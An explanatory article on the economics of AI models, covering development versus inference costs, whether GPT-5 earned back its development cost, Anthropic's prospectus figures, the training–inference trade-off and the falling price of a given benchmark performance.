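# Training cost, copying cost and the economics of deploying one AI model as millions of workers

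## Training a model, copying it and running it: what each costs

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude costs a great deal to develop and very little to duplicate. Once a company has paid for a model that can answer customers or write software, it can use that model in one office or in a hundred thousand. Books, recorded music, software and medicines have the same pattern of costs, which economists have long studied. Unlike copies of a book, copies of an AI model do work that employers would otherwise pay people to do, and each copy occupies expensive computer chips while it works. People often lump several different costs together when they talk about "copying" a model, but most of the economics depends on distinguishing them.

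### From training to agents

Today's models are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength. Training is the one-time computation that sets the weights. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights a little to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a long first stage, pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a shorter second stage in which developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The result is a file containing the weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

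Development cost includes training the finished model as well as the experiments, staff and failed runs behind it. By the end of 2025, it had reached hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

Inference means running a trained model to get output, and somebody pays for it every time a person asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Sellers usually meter it in tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading computing power as a commodity, treats training as a one-time investment and inference as an expense that continues as long as people use the model. The expense also varies with the question. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which also takes computation.

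An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own record of the work so far. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. AI "workers" generally means agents.

### What copying can mean

Of training, copying and running a model, only copying costs close to nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run its weights. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *DeepSeek V4* (2026) that it was 865 gigabytes at release, under a licence that permits almost any use. That fits on a one-terabyte home computer drive. The chip maker NVIDIA tells users of its deployment software to allow between an hour and a half and three hours for the first download. Over a link of ten gigabits a second inside a data centre, the same transfer would take about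 twelve minutes.

Running the copy for a year costs far more than making it. In one of its standard configurations for the August 2026 version of the model, NVIDIA uses eight of its H200 chips as a single worker. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median list price of an H200 in November 2026 at $4.61 an hour, with individual listings from $2.09 to $13.78. At the median, eight chips rent for about $37 an hour, or about $320,000 for a year of continuous use. That is roughly three thousand times the $110 that leaving the whole server idle through a three-hour download would add to the price of the copy.

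One server can run many instances, however, because a single set of weights in memory can serve many requests at once. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its setup guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro* includes a command that limits an eight-chip server to 512 simultaneous requests. If a server rents for $37 an hour, each instance costs 37 cents an hour when the server keeps a hundred busy and $37 when it keeps only one busy. Adding an instance to a half-empty server therefore has almost no marginal cost, but the first instance that does not fit requires another eight chips. Any single figure for the hourly cost of an instance is an average that assumes the servers are kept reasonably full.

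Measured costs support this. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives a cost of 30 cents per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second. The test used eight input tokens for every output token, so a user running such a stream continuously would spend about 50 cents an hour. An agent that rereads long files at every step would cost more.

Fitting an instance into a job also costs money. A model by itself has no access to a company's customer records and no rule for when to hand a complaint to a person. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes an independent company that adapts one of Alibaba's Qwen models and runs it on Alibaba's paid cloud service. The company has to pay for engineering and integration on top of the price of the model. It may have to retrain its add-ons when it moves to another family of models, and it learns how to evaluate the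 model and handle its failures only through repeated use. Supervision is a further expense. According to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, worries about reliability and security are among the main things holding back the adoption of agents. The remedies they recommend (confining agents to controlled environments, watching them in real time and tracing their actions) all require money and staff.

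A firm can spread part of this third expense over many copies. If it has five hundred identical support desks, it can write the connecting software once. But the hours people spend checking output grow in proportion to the number of copies, unless the firm checks a smaller share of the work as it comes to trust the agents.

### Average cost

A fixed cost does not depend on how many units a firm makes or sells. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, here one more hour of a running instance. If F is the fixed cost of developing a model, m the marginal cost of an hour and Q the number of hours sold, the total cost is F + mQ. Dividing by Q gives the average cost of an hour:

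average cost = F/Q + m

Suppose a maker spends $5 billion on development and an agent-hour costs $5 to run. Both numbers are invented. The last column of the table converts the hours into people, assuming each person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Agent-hours sold (Q) | Development cost per hour (F/Q) | Running cost per hour (m) | Average cost per hour | Full-time people for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
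| 1 million | $5,000 | $5 | $5,005 | 500 |
| 1 billion | $5 | $5 | $10 | 500,000 |
| 100 billion | $0.05 | $5 | $5.05 | 50 million |

At the scale of a mid-sized company, the model is extremely expensive per hour of work. At the scale of a large industry, development and running each cost $5 an hour, for an average of $10. At the scale of a large country's workforce, with a hundred times as many hours, development adds only $0.05 an hour and the average falls to $5.05. More hours cannot bring the average below $5, so getting below that requires a lower running cost.

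Suppose a person costs $30 an hour for the same work. Each agent-hour then saves $25, so recovering the $5 billion takes 200 million hours, the yearly work of 100,000 people. If a human reviewer, also at $30 an hour, spends ten minutes checking each hour of the agent's output, that adds $5 and doubles the marginal cost. The review cost per hour does not shrink as the maker sells more hours. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) formally models this choice between a person and an agent. It spreads the training cost over the number of deployments, charges each deployment its own operating cost, and adds a penalty for the risk of errors, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. It lists integration, maintenance and oversight alongside inference as recurring costs, and concludes that the evidence does not support the claim that AI has zero marginal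 cost. The model takes the number of deployments as given, but for a real maker that number is the main uncertainty. Time is also limited, because if a better model displaces this one after a year, reaching a billion hours before then means keeping about 114,000 agents at work day and night.

Human workers have no equivalent of F/Q. If schooling and training cost $200,000 a person and a career lasts 80,000 hours, training adds $2.50 to the cost of each hour of work, for the millionth worker as much as for the first. Training a million such workers costs $200 billion. Teachers can share a textbook or a recorded lecture among any number of students, but every student still has to do the learning. An AI model can be trained once and then copied, a property that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, calls "train once, deploy many". Because every copy benefits from the training, it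 makes sense to spend far more on one model than on educating one person. Epoch AI compares the tens of thousands of chips that train a frontier model with the few dozen that run a copy of it, and derives increasing returns to scale from the same property.

### Nonrival weights, rival chips

Economists call a good nonrival when one person can use it without leaving less for others, as with a recipe. A good is excludable when its owner can keep out people who have not paid. Citing the economist Paul Romer's 1990 work on growth, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) argue in *Evolving the Productivity Equation* that a trained model is nonrival, and that licences, subscriptions and access controls make it excludable. They hold that this combination separates it from human labour, because nobody can clone a person.

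They are right about the weights, but a thousand queries take about a thousand times the computation of one, and a chip working on one customer's request has that much less capacity for the next. They nevertheless write that a customer-service agent can handle a thousand queries as easily as one, and Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) similarly writes in *AI and the Economy* that a trained model can reach millions of users at minimal extra cost. Both statements apply a property of the file to the machine that runs it.

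The rental market leaves little doubt that chips are rival. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks H100 chips for immediate hire as sold out from February to April 2026. In Sarı's index, the median price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the listings behind it change monthly. A developer could send its model's weights to a thousand data centres in a day and still have no more agent-hours to sell if other customers had already taken the chips.

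Excludability is partly the maker's choice. Most leading American companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the output. DeepSeek released its weights, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Keeping weights secret also takes effort. RAND, an American research organisation, devoted a 2024 report to securing them. Its first-named researcher explained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the report focused on weights because they combine many costly inputs in one file. A thief gets the model without spending the $5 billion and needs only the chips to run it. A rival can also reproduce some of a stronger model's abilities without theft by distillation, which means training a model on the stronger one's outputs. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did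 this with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Why marginal-cost pricing cannot repay development

Suppose the weights in the invented example leak, or the maker publishes them. Any company with chips can then sell the same agent at a cost of $5 an hour, with no development bill to recover. If one seller charges $7, another gains by charging $6, so competition drives the price down towards $5, and the maker has to follow. At a price p, the maker's profit is (p − m)Q − F. When p equals m, each hour brings in only what it costs to run, so the first term is zero and the maker loses F, the full $5 billion, however many hours it sells.

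To break even, the maker has to charge at least F/Q more than marginal cost. That markup is $5 an hour if it sells a billion hours and five cents if it sells 100 billion. At $10 an hour, a customer who values the work at $7 won't buy it, even though $5 would cover the cost of running the model. But a maker that expected to sell at $5 would have had no commercial reason to develop the model.

The maker therefore needs either something that keeps the price above marginal cost or a subsidy. Secrecy can keep the price up, as can a legal right such as a patent, a copyright or an enforceable licence. A lead over competitors can also do so while it lasts; Casper and colleagues put open-weight models between 3 and 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A subsidy can come from investors, a government or another line of business. Alibaba, for example, can earn money from the cloud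 service on which customers run its Qwen models. A chip shortage is no substitute for these, because it raises the price of an agent-hour but the extra money goes to whoever owns the chips.

Has any AI developer earned back its fixed cost? How fast is the cost of running a model falling? How many agent-hours can the world's chips supply? If those hours become cheap and plentiful, what will happen to economic growth, wages and the firms that now employ people to do the same work? Does the need to recover billions of dollars during a short lead over competitors push developers to deploy a model before anyone can oversee it well?

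## GPT-5: whether one model earned back its development cost

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the companies' chief executives, have both suggested that their models make money even in years when their companies lose it. On their account, each model earns enough to cover its own development, but the company loses money because it is already spending more on the next one. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tested this claim in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), using GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They wrote the study for Epoch AI together with Exponential View, a technology newsletter. They relied on press reports and company statements because they had no access to OpenAI's books. They published the study in January 2026 and revised their figures in March, after new information and comments from people familiar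 with the matter.

### Four months of sales

OpenAI does not publish financial results for single models, so the estimate covers everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, including older models such as GPT-4o. Monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Sevilla and colleagues assume exponential growth between those points, which gives $6.1 billion for the four months.

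The estimate of inference cost starts from OpenAI's reported gross margin for 2025, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A margin of 33% on the year's revenue of $13.1 billion implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models. The months counted for GPT-5 brought in a little under half of that revenue, so their share of the cost is $4.1 billion, plus $0.2 billion for servers and networking.

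| GPT-5's four months | Estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference and related computing | 4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff outside research | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| **Result before research** | **−0.1** |
| Research and development, mid-April to early August | 5.3 |

The gross margin comes to about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. The January version put it near 50%. In March, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs, which no longer includes running models for free ChatGPT users. After paying for staff, marketing and offices, but before paying for any research, OpenAI roughly broke even over the period, though the estimate ranges from a 30% loss to a 10% profit.

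The last line of the table is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Of this, $8.3 billion went to computing for research, about $4.6 billion to research staff, and the rest to data, offices and other equipment. Sevilla and colleagues count everything OpenAI spent on research and development between the release of an earlier model, o3, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August as GPT-5's development cost. Because spending was rising through the year, they assign those months 35% of the annual total. On these figures, GPT-5 earned back about a third of its development cost before OpenAI replaced it.

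OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 later reached the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that they show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of total costs. The revenue matches the estimate almost exactly. Sevilla and colleagues' figures for research and inference add up to $24 billion, which leaves $10 billion of the costs for Microsoft's share of revenue, other staff, marketing and everything else. A full-year total can't confirm what OpenAI spent in four particular months, but it gives no reason to think that Sevilla and colleagues overestimated the company's costs.

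### Which costs belong to the model

The largest item in dispute is spending on free users, which made up between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If free use counts as advertising, as it does at some companies, only the $4.5 billion spent on paying users that year belongs in the cost of serving customers. GPT-5's gross profit then rises to about $3.8 billion, still $1.5 billion short of the research bill. The original 50% margin would also have left a shortfall of more than $2 billion. Counting Microsoft's share of revenue, reportedly about 20%, or $1.2 billion for the period, would lower the profit. Sevilla and colleagues leave this share out because it divides the proceeds between two companies and has little to do with what a model costs to run.

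The research bill also depends on what is counted. The $5.3 billion includes everything OpenAI's researchers did in those months, on any project, which is why it far exceeds the hundreds of millions of dollars usually given for developing a leading system. It leaves out earlier reasoning models, such as o1, from which GPT-5 probably benefited, and it includes work that will help later models. If only the computing part of research counts, and it made up the same share as over the whole year, the bill falls to about $2.9 billion. A gross profit of $1.8 billion does not cover that, but the $3.8 billion from paying users does. If GPT-5 has to earn back only a final training run costing a few hundred million dollars, it did so several times over. So Altman and Amodei could be right about the training run while Sevilla and colleagues are right about total research spending. The total seems better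 for judging a business, because developing a model like GPT-5 has so far also required paying for experiments that failed.

Time on sale matters about as much. OpenAI was making roughly $600 million of gross profit a month at the end of 2025 and about $700 million in February 2026. At those rates GPT-5 would have needed another five or six months to repay the remaining $3.5 billion, for a total of nine or ten. It did not have that long, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same product extends the period but adds the cost of developing GPT-5.2. Sevilla and colleagues put the combined gross profit at about $4 billion by March and the combined research cost at more than $7 billion. They thought three more months might close the gap, but at February's rate it would have taken a little over four.

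### A loss on the model or a loss on its successor

Two different situations can produce the same annual loss. Suppose a model costs D to develop and earns a gross profit of rD while it is on sale, and suppose the company spends gD on its successor during the same period. Leaving other overheads aside:

profit on the model = (r − 1)D

company's result for the period = (r − g)D

If a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion while its maker spends $4 billion on the next one, the model makes $1 billion but the company loses $2 billion. This is the case Altman and Amodei describe, with r above 1 but below g. An investor can reasonably accept these losses, since the company would become profitable once development budgets stopped growing. If r is below 1, the company loses money even if development costs stay flat. GPT-5's r was about 0.35 on the main estimate and 0.7 with free users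 counted as marketing.

The objection to the optimistic reading is that OpenAI had to build a successor. If it had stopped at GPT-5, many of its customers would have moved to Gemini or Claude within the year. On this view, development is a recurring cost of staying in business. Spread over GPT-5's four months, the $5.3 billion development cost comes to about $1.3 billion a month, against a gross profit of less than $0.5 billion a month. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out very quickly, and these figures fit that comparison well.

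A model becomes obsolete only because rivals can afford to develop better ones. If investors stopped funding new models at every company at once, the existing ones would stay on sale for years, and a positive gross margin would eventually repay their development cost. This argument applies to the industry more than to any single company. It also assumes that margins would hold, but companies selling similar models with no new ones to offer would have strong reason to cut prices, and prices for a given level of performance are already falling fast.

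Growth could also raise r, because a later model sells into a larger market. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. But its spending on computing has kept pace, growing about threefold a year according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If revenue and computing spending both triple, the company grows but gets no closer to earning back what it spent on a model.

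### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are better evidence because they come from the company itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the six months to June, against compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion.

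*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that computing went to research and development, and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. A third would be about $3 billion, or 18 cents for each dollar of revenue. If that is right, Anthropic kept more than 80% of its revenue after paying for the computing its customers used, compared with a reported gross margin of 40% in 2025. Such a large improvement in so short a time is somewhat suspect. The result depends on whether "customers" includes free users, and a full gross margin would also subtract costs other than computing.

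The prospectus also reports a net loss of about $80 billion for the half-year, which has almost nothing to do with the cost of models. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts operating income at $1.62 billion after excluding this expense and some other non-cash items, including pay in shares. Day-to-day operations also brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

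The quarterly figures are more relevant to the dispute about successors. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 for each dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million. Operating profit is calculated after research costs, so for those three months sales of existing models paid for both running them and developing their successors, which means that r exceeded g in the terms used above.

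*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's operating profit turned into a loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Revenue grew by 46%, to $17.0 billion, while spending on computing grew by 76%, to $9.9 billion. Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to the short-term capacity, which cost more than its usual contracts, according to Sacra, an investment research site. Two quarters with opposite results are a short record, but they establish that a frontier developer can pay for its next model out of current sales, at least while revenue is growing faster than spending on computing.

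Josh You estimates that Anthropic's computing bill has grown about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, equal to about four days of spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

Much of the future spending is already under contract. Anthropic's amended November prospectus listed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy and lease, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion for computing outside that total. About $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). That averages roughly $105 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

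Some of these contracts run for as long as twenty years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). GPT-5 lasted four months, but replacing a model does not make its chips worthless, because they can train or run the next one. The danger is that demand will fall short. Customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave, whereas Tully finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the main contracts in its first filing. In the amended version, the company warns that it may have made commitments "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized".

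### How much training is worth buying

Expected use determines how much a developer should spend on training, because extra training can make a model cheaper to run. Suppose a company wants a given level of performance and expects to sell N tokens over the model's life. Let T be its spending on training, and suppose that the cost of running the model falls as T rises, so that each token costs kT^(−c), where k is a constant. The exponent c measures the training–inference trade-off: 1% more training cuts the cost of inference by about c%. Total spending is

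S = T + NkT^(−c)

Spending is lowest where the derivative with respect to T is zero:

1 − cNkT^(−c−1) = 0

Multiplying by T gives

T = c × NkT^(−c)

The last expression, NkT^(−c), is total spending on inference, so the cheapest plan spends c times as much on training as on inference.

Suppose c = 1 and a company expects to spend $1 billion on training and $4 billion on inference. Doubling the training budget to $2 billion halves the inference bill to $2 billion, so the total falls from $5 billion to $4 billion. Doubling the training budget again, to $4 billion, cuts inference to $1 billion and brings the total back to $5 billion.

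When c is 1, solving for T gives T = √(Nk), so four times the expected use justifies twice the training. If a rival's release shortens a model's commercial life and cuts its sales to a quarter of what the company expected, the company should have spent half as much on training and cannot recover the difference.

The most direct way to move cost from inference to training is to train a smaller model for longer. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the standard approximations that training takes 6nd arithmetic operations and inference takes 2nt, where n is the number of weights, d the number of training tokens and t the number of tokens customers use. The ratio of training to inference computation is therefore 3d/t, so the two are equal once customers have used three times as many tokens as the model trained on. A smaller model makes each token cheaper to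 process but needs more training data to reach the same quality.

The extra training a smaller model needs to match a larger one can be estimated from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula relating a model's error to its size and its training data. Hao and Merrill cite estimates that put both of the formula's exponents near 0.35. At that value, halving a model from the size that makes training cheapest for a given quality requires 2.5 times as much data to keep the same quality. Because computation depends on size multiplied by data, training costs only 25% more, while each token costs half as much to run. Halving the model again requires a further 6.6 times as much data and makes training 3.3 times as expensive. The trade-off c is therefore about 3 for the first halving and 0.6 for the second. The rule T = c × inference spending still holds at the size that minimizes total spending,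 using the value of c at that size, but c varies between models.

Distillation can have a similar effect if the developer distils its own large model into a small one and serves customers with that. Longer reasoning shifts costs the other way, saving on training by getting better answers out of an existing model but making every answer more expensive. This makes sense for a mathematical problem that someone will pose once, but training the skill into the model would probably be cheaper for a billion similar customer-service questions.

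Companies also choose how good a model to build, which the simple rule treats as fixed. In Hao and Merrill's theory, better models attract more customers and sell for higher prices, and a single seller picks the size, data and output that maximise its profit. Current training budgets are too large to maximise profit if customers' willingness to pay rises only with the logarithm of quality, but they make sense if it rises almost in proportion to quality. Because the seller has no competitors, the theory leaves out the risk that a rival displaces its model after four months, which would make large training budgets harder to justify.

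### Actual budgets

The table compares spending on computing for research with spending on inference. The OpenAI figures come from Sevilla and colleagues, and the Anthropic figures for early 2026 come from Downing's report. Epoch AI compiled the rest, using press reports for Anthropic in 2025 and share prospectuses for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers.

| Company and period | Research computing | Inference | Ratio |
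|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | over $4.4 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 1.5 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

The two largest companies are fairly close to an even split, as the rule would predict for c near 1. That may be partly a coincidence, because research computing includes experiments and abandoned models, whereas T in the formula covers only the training that makes a particular model cheaper to run. This year's training is also for next year's customers. If use triples each year and c is 1, a company should at any time be spending three times as much on training as on inference. OpenAI spent less than that on training in 2025, and MiniMax was close to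 that ratio. Z.ai's ratio makes sense only if the company expected far more use than it had.

The split also determines the gross margin a developer needs. A company that isn't growing and spends c dollars on training for every dollar of inference must have c/(1 + c) of its revenue left after serving customers to pay for the training. When c is 1, that is 50%, or 75% if use is tripling, and neither figure covers staff. GPT-5's margin of 30% would have supported only 43 cents of training for each dollar of inference. OpenAI was spending 94 cents on research computing alone, and investors supplied the difference.

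## From o3 to DeepSeek V4: the falling price of a given level of performance

A developer has only a short time to earn back a model's cost before customers stop paying well for what the model can do. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to a 13-fold fall every year.

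### Pricing a test score

Prices per token are a poor guide to the price of a given level of performance, because a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them to solve the same problem. Roodman instead measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) covering mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess. Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "When thinking becomes as cheap as electricity", explains the procedure. A larger reasoning budget makes a model's answers more expensive and often more accurate, so each model has a curve of cost against score. Roodman compared the curves of many models to find the lowest cost of reaching a chosen score at a given date, then tracked how that cost changed.

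His best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. The paper dates o3 to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini; the full o3 followed in April. Even counting from January, the price fell about 80-fold a year.

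At the average rate, the price would fall only 47-fold in 18 months. It probably fell faster in this example because models had only recently reached that score when the example begins. The cost of a newly reached level falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better techniques bring the price down. The early months therefore matter most to a developer. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, and at the initial rate, the cost of a new level of performance falls by more than three quarters in that time.

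The rate also varies by subject, from about 40% a quarter for games to just over 50% for mathematics, and it is not always steady. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

### Chips, software and profit margins

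In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) divided the fall in price among better chips, better software and thinner profit margins. They estimated how fast the cost of a given benchmark score fell by combining archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used. For chips, they used an outside estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance drops 30% a year. To separate software from margins, they looked at open-weight models alone. Any company may host these models, so competition should keep markups low, and any fall that better chips can't explain should come from software. If the cost fell faster across all models, they attributed the difference to shrinking margins.

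| Source of the yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| **All three multiplied together** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

These estimates are rough. The 90% range for the GPQA total runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, and the margin figure is a ratio of two such estimates, so the gap between 1.2 and 2.5 may mean little. The chip figure is more certain. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds NVIDIA's recent GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, or roughly a 1.5-fold gain each year. But customers don't always receive that gain, since the median rent of the newest chips more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026.

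Software here means everything that reduces the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient ways of generating tokens, and training that teaches models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. Each of GPT-5.2's output tokens cost a little over three times as much, but the whole test cost about a third as much.

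Subsidies from investors have probably lowered some prices. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how the curve would look with the companies' losses added back. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) compares early AI prices to a drug dealer's free first sample and argues that prices rise once users depend on the product. But subsidies cannot account for a 13-fold fall year after year. If running costs stayed the same, a seller that began by charging exactly its running cost would have to subsidize 92% of that cost after one year and more than 99% after two. OpenAI's reported gross margin for 2025 was 33% even with free users' computing counted as a cost, so on average its revenue more than covered running its models, though an individual cheap model may still sell at a loss.

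### From the price of a token to the cost of a job

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 listed prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. The price per token of the same model fell by only 7% a year. Most of the saving went to customers who switched models, because new models went on sale at about the same price as the weaker ones they surpassed. In the first seven months of 2026, the price of a given capability level did not fall.

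Roodman's 13-fold fall is 92% a year. Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it averages over every model on sale, whereas Roodman followed the cheapest. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the cut-off. Much of the remaining gap is probably because newer models need fewer tokens to answer the same question, which price per token doesn't measure. Some of it may come from the benchmarks. Six of the nine that Zhu could check showed signs consistent with test questions having leaked into training data, and without those six Zhu's central estimate dropped from 40% a year to 29%.

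Zhu also tried to price completed tasks but could not establish whether the cost had risen or fallen, and withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's series of cheapest options, so they do not contradict Roodman. Other measurements show large falls in cost. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses the testing company Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task, and finds that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* gives three estimates for one programming benchmark. In the slowest, the cost halves every 2.4 months, which is also about a thirtyfold fall per year.

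Those are still test problems, whereas an agent doing a job may take a hundred steps and usually has to reread its earlier work at each one. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to the agent's record, 500 of them written by the model. The model then reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the hundredth, or about 10 million in total. ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek* reproduces DeepSeek's August 2026 price list, where V4 Pro cost $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. At those prices the task costs $4.44, about 3,400 times as much as a single step with no earlier work to reread. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost, because the record is on average twice as long and the model reads it twice as many times.

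Sellers can avoid most of this by keeping the results of earlier reading in memory, a technique called caching. DeepSeek charged $0.003625 per million tokens for input it had already processed, which brings the cost of the example down to 17 cents. The cost of doing the same work with the same model at the same list prices can therefore vary by a factor of 27, depending on how well the customer and the host have set it up.

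Estimates for programming tools show a similar difference in cost between questions and agents. The data scientist Roni Kobrosly estimated that computing costs $21.31 a month for a heavy user of coding agents, compared with 87 cents for someone who mainly uses autocomplete. The agent user makes fewer requests, about 77 a day against 92, so each request costs nearly thirty times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, stayed roughly constant in their data. A single run cost thousands of dollars for some models.

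The cost of a job also includes checking. According to Huxiu's article, correct benchmark answers only lead to useful business results if the model can finish whole tasks reliably and someone verifies the work. Suppose the model's part of a job costs $5 and a person's review costs another $5. A 13-fold fall in the model's cost brings the total from $10 to about $5.40, a saving of 46%. Another 13-fold fall saves only 36 cents more. How AI bills compare with salaries in support and programming therefore depends heavily on how much review the work needs.

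### Toby Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress in AI is making models more expensive to use. He holds that reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. To get the benefit, customers have to pay for the extra tokens each time they use the model, however widely the developer sells it.

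Ord also argued that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference. He used a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from around 20% to around 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from around 33% to around 66%, about half as far. Matching the larger gain would therefore take two such increases in training, or 10,000 times as much. In the notation of the training–inference trade-off:

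c = log 100 / log 10,000 = 0.5

With c at 0.5, the cheapest plan spends only half as much on this kind of training as on inference.

Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning costs more at each use and that harder tasks often need more steps. It disputes how long the higher cost lasts, since the cost of reaching a given capability was falling roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If a complex piece of work cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a 10-fold annual decline would cut the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its horizontal axis, and a separate study found that a better training algorithm more than doubled the return to reinforcement learning, though at much smaller scale. Doubling the return in Ord's comparison would raise c to 1.

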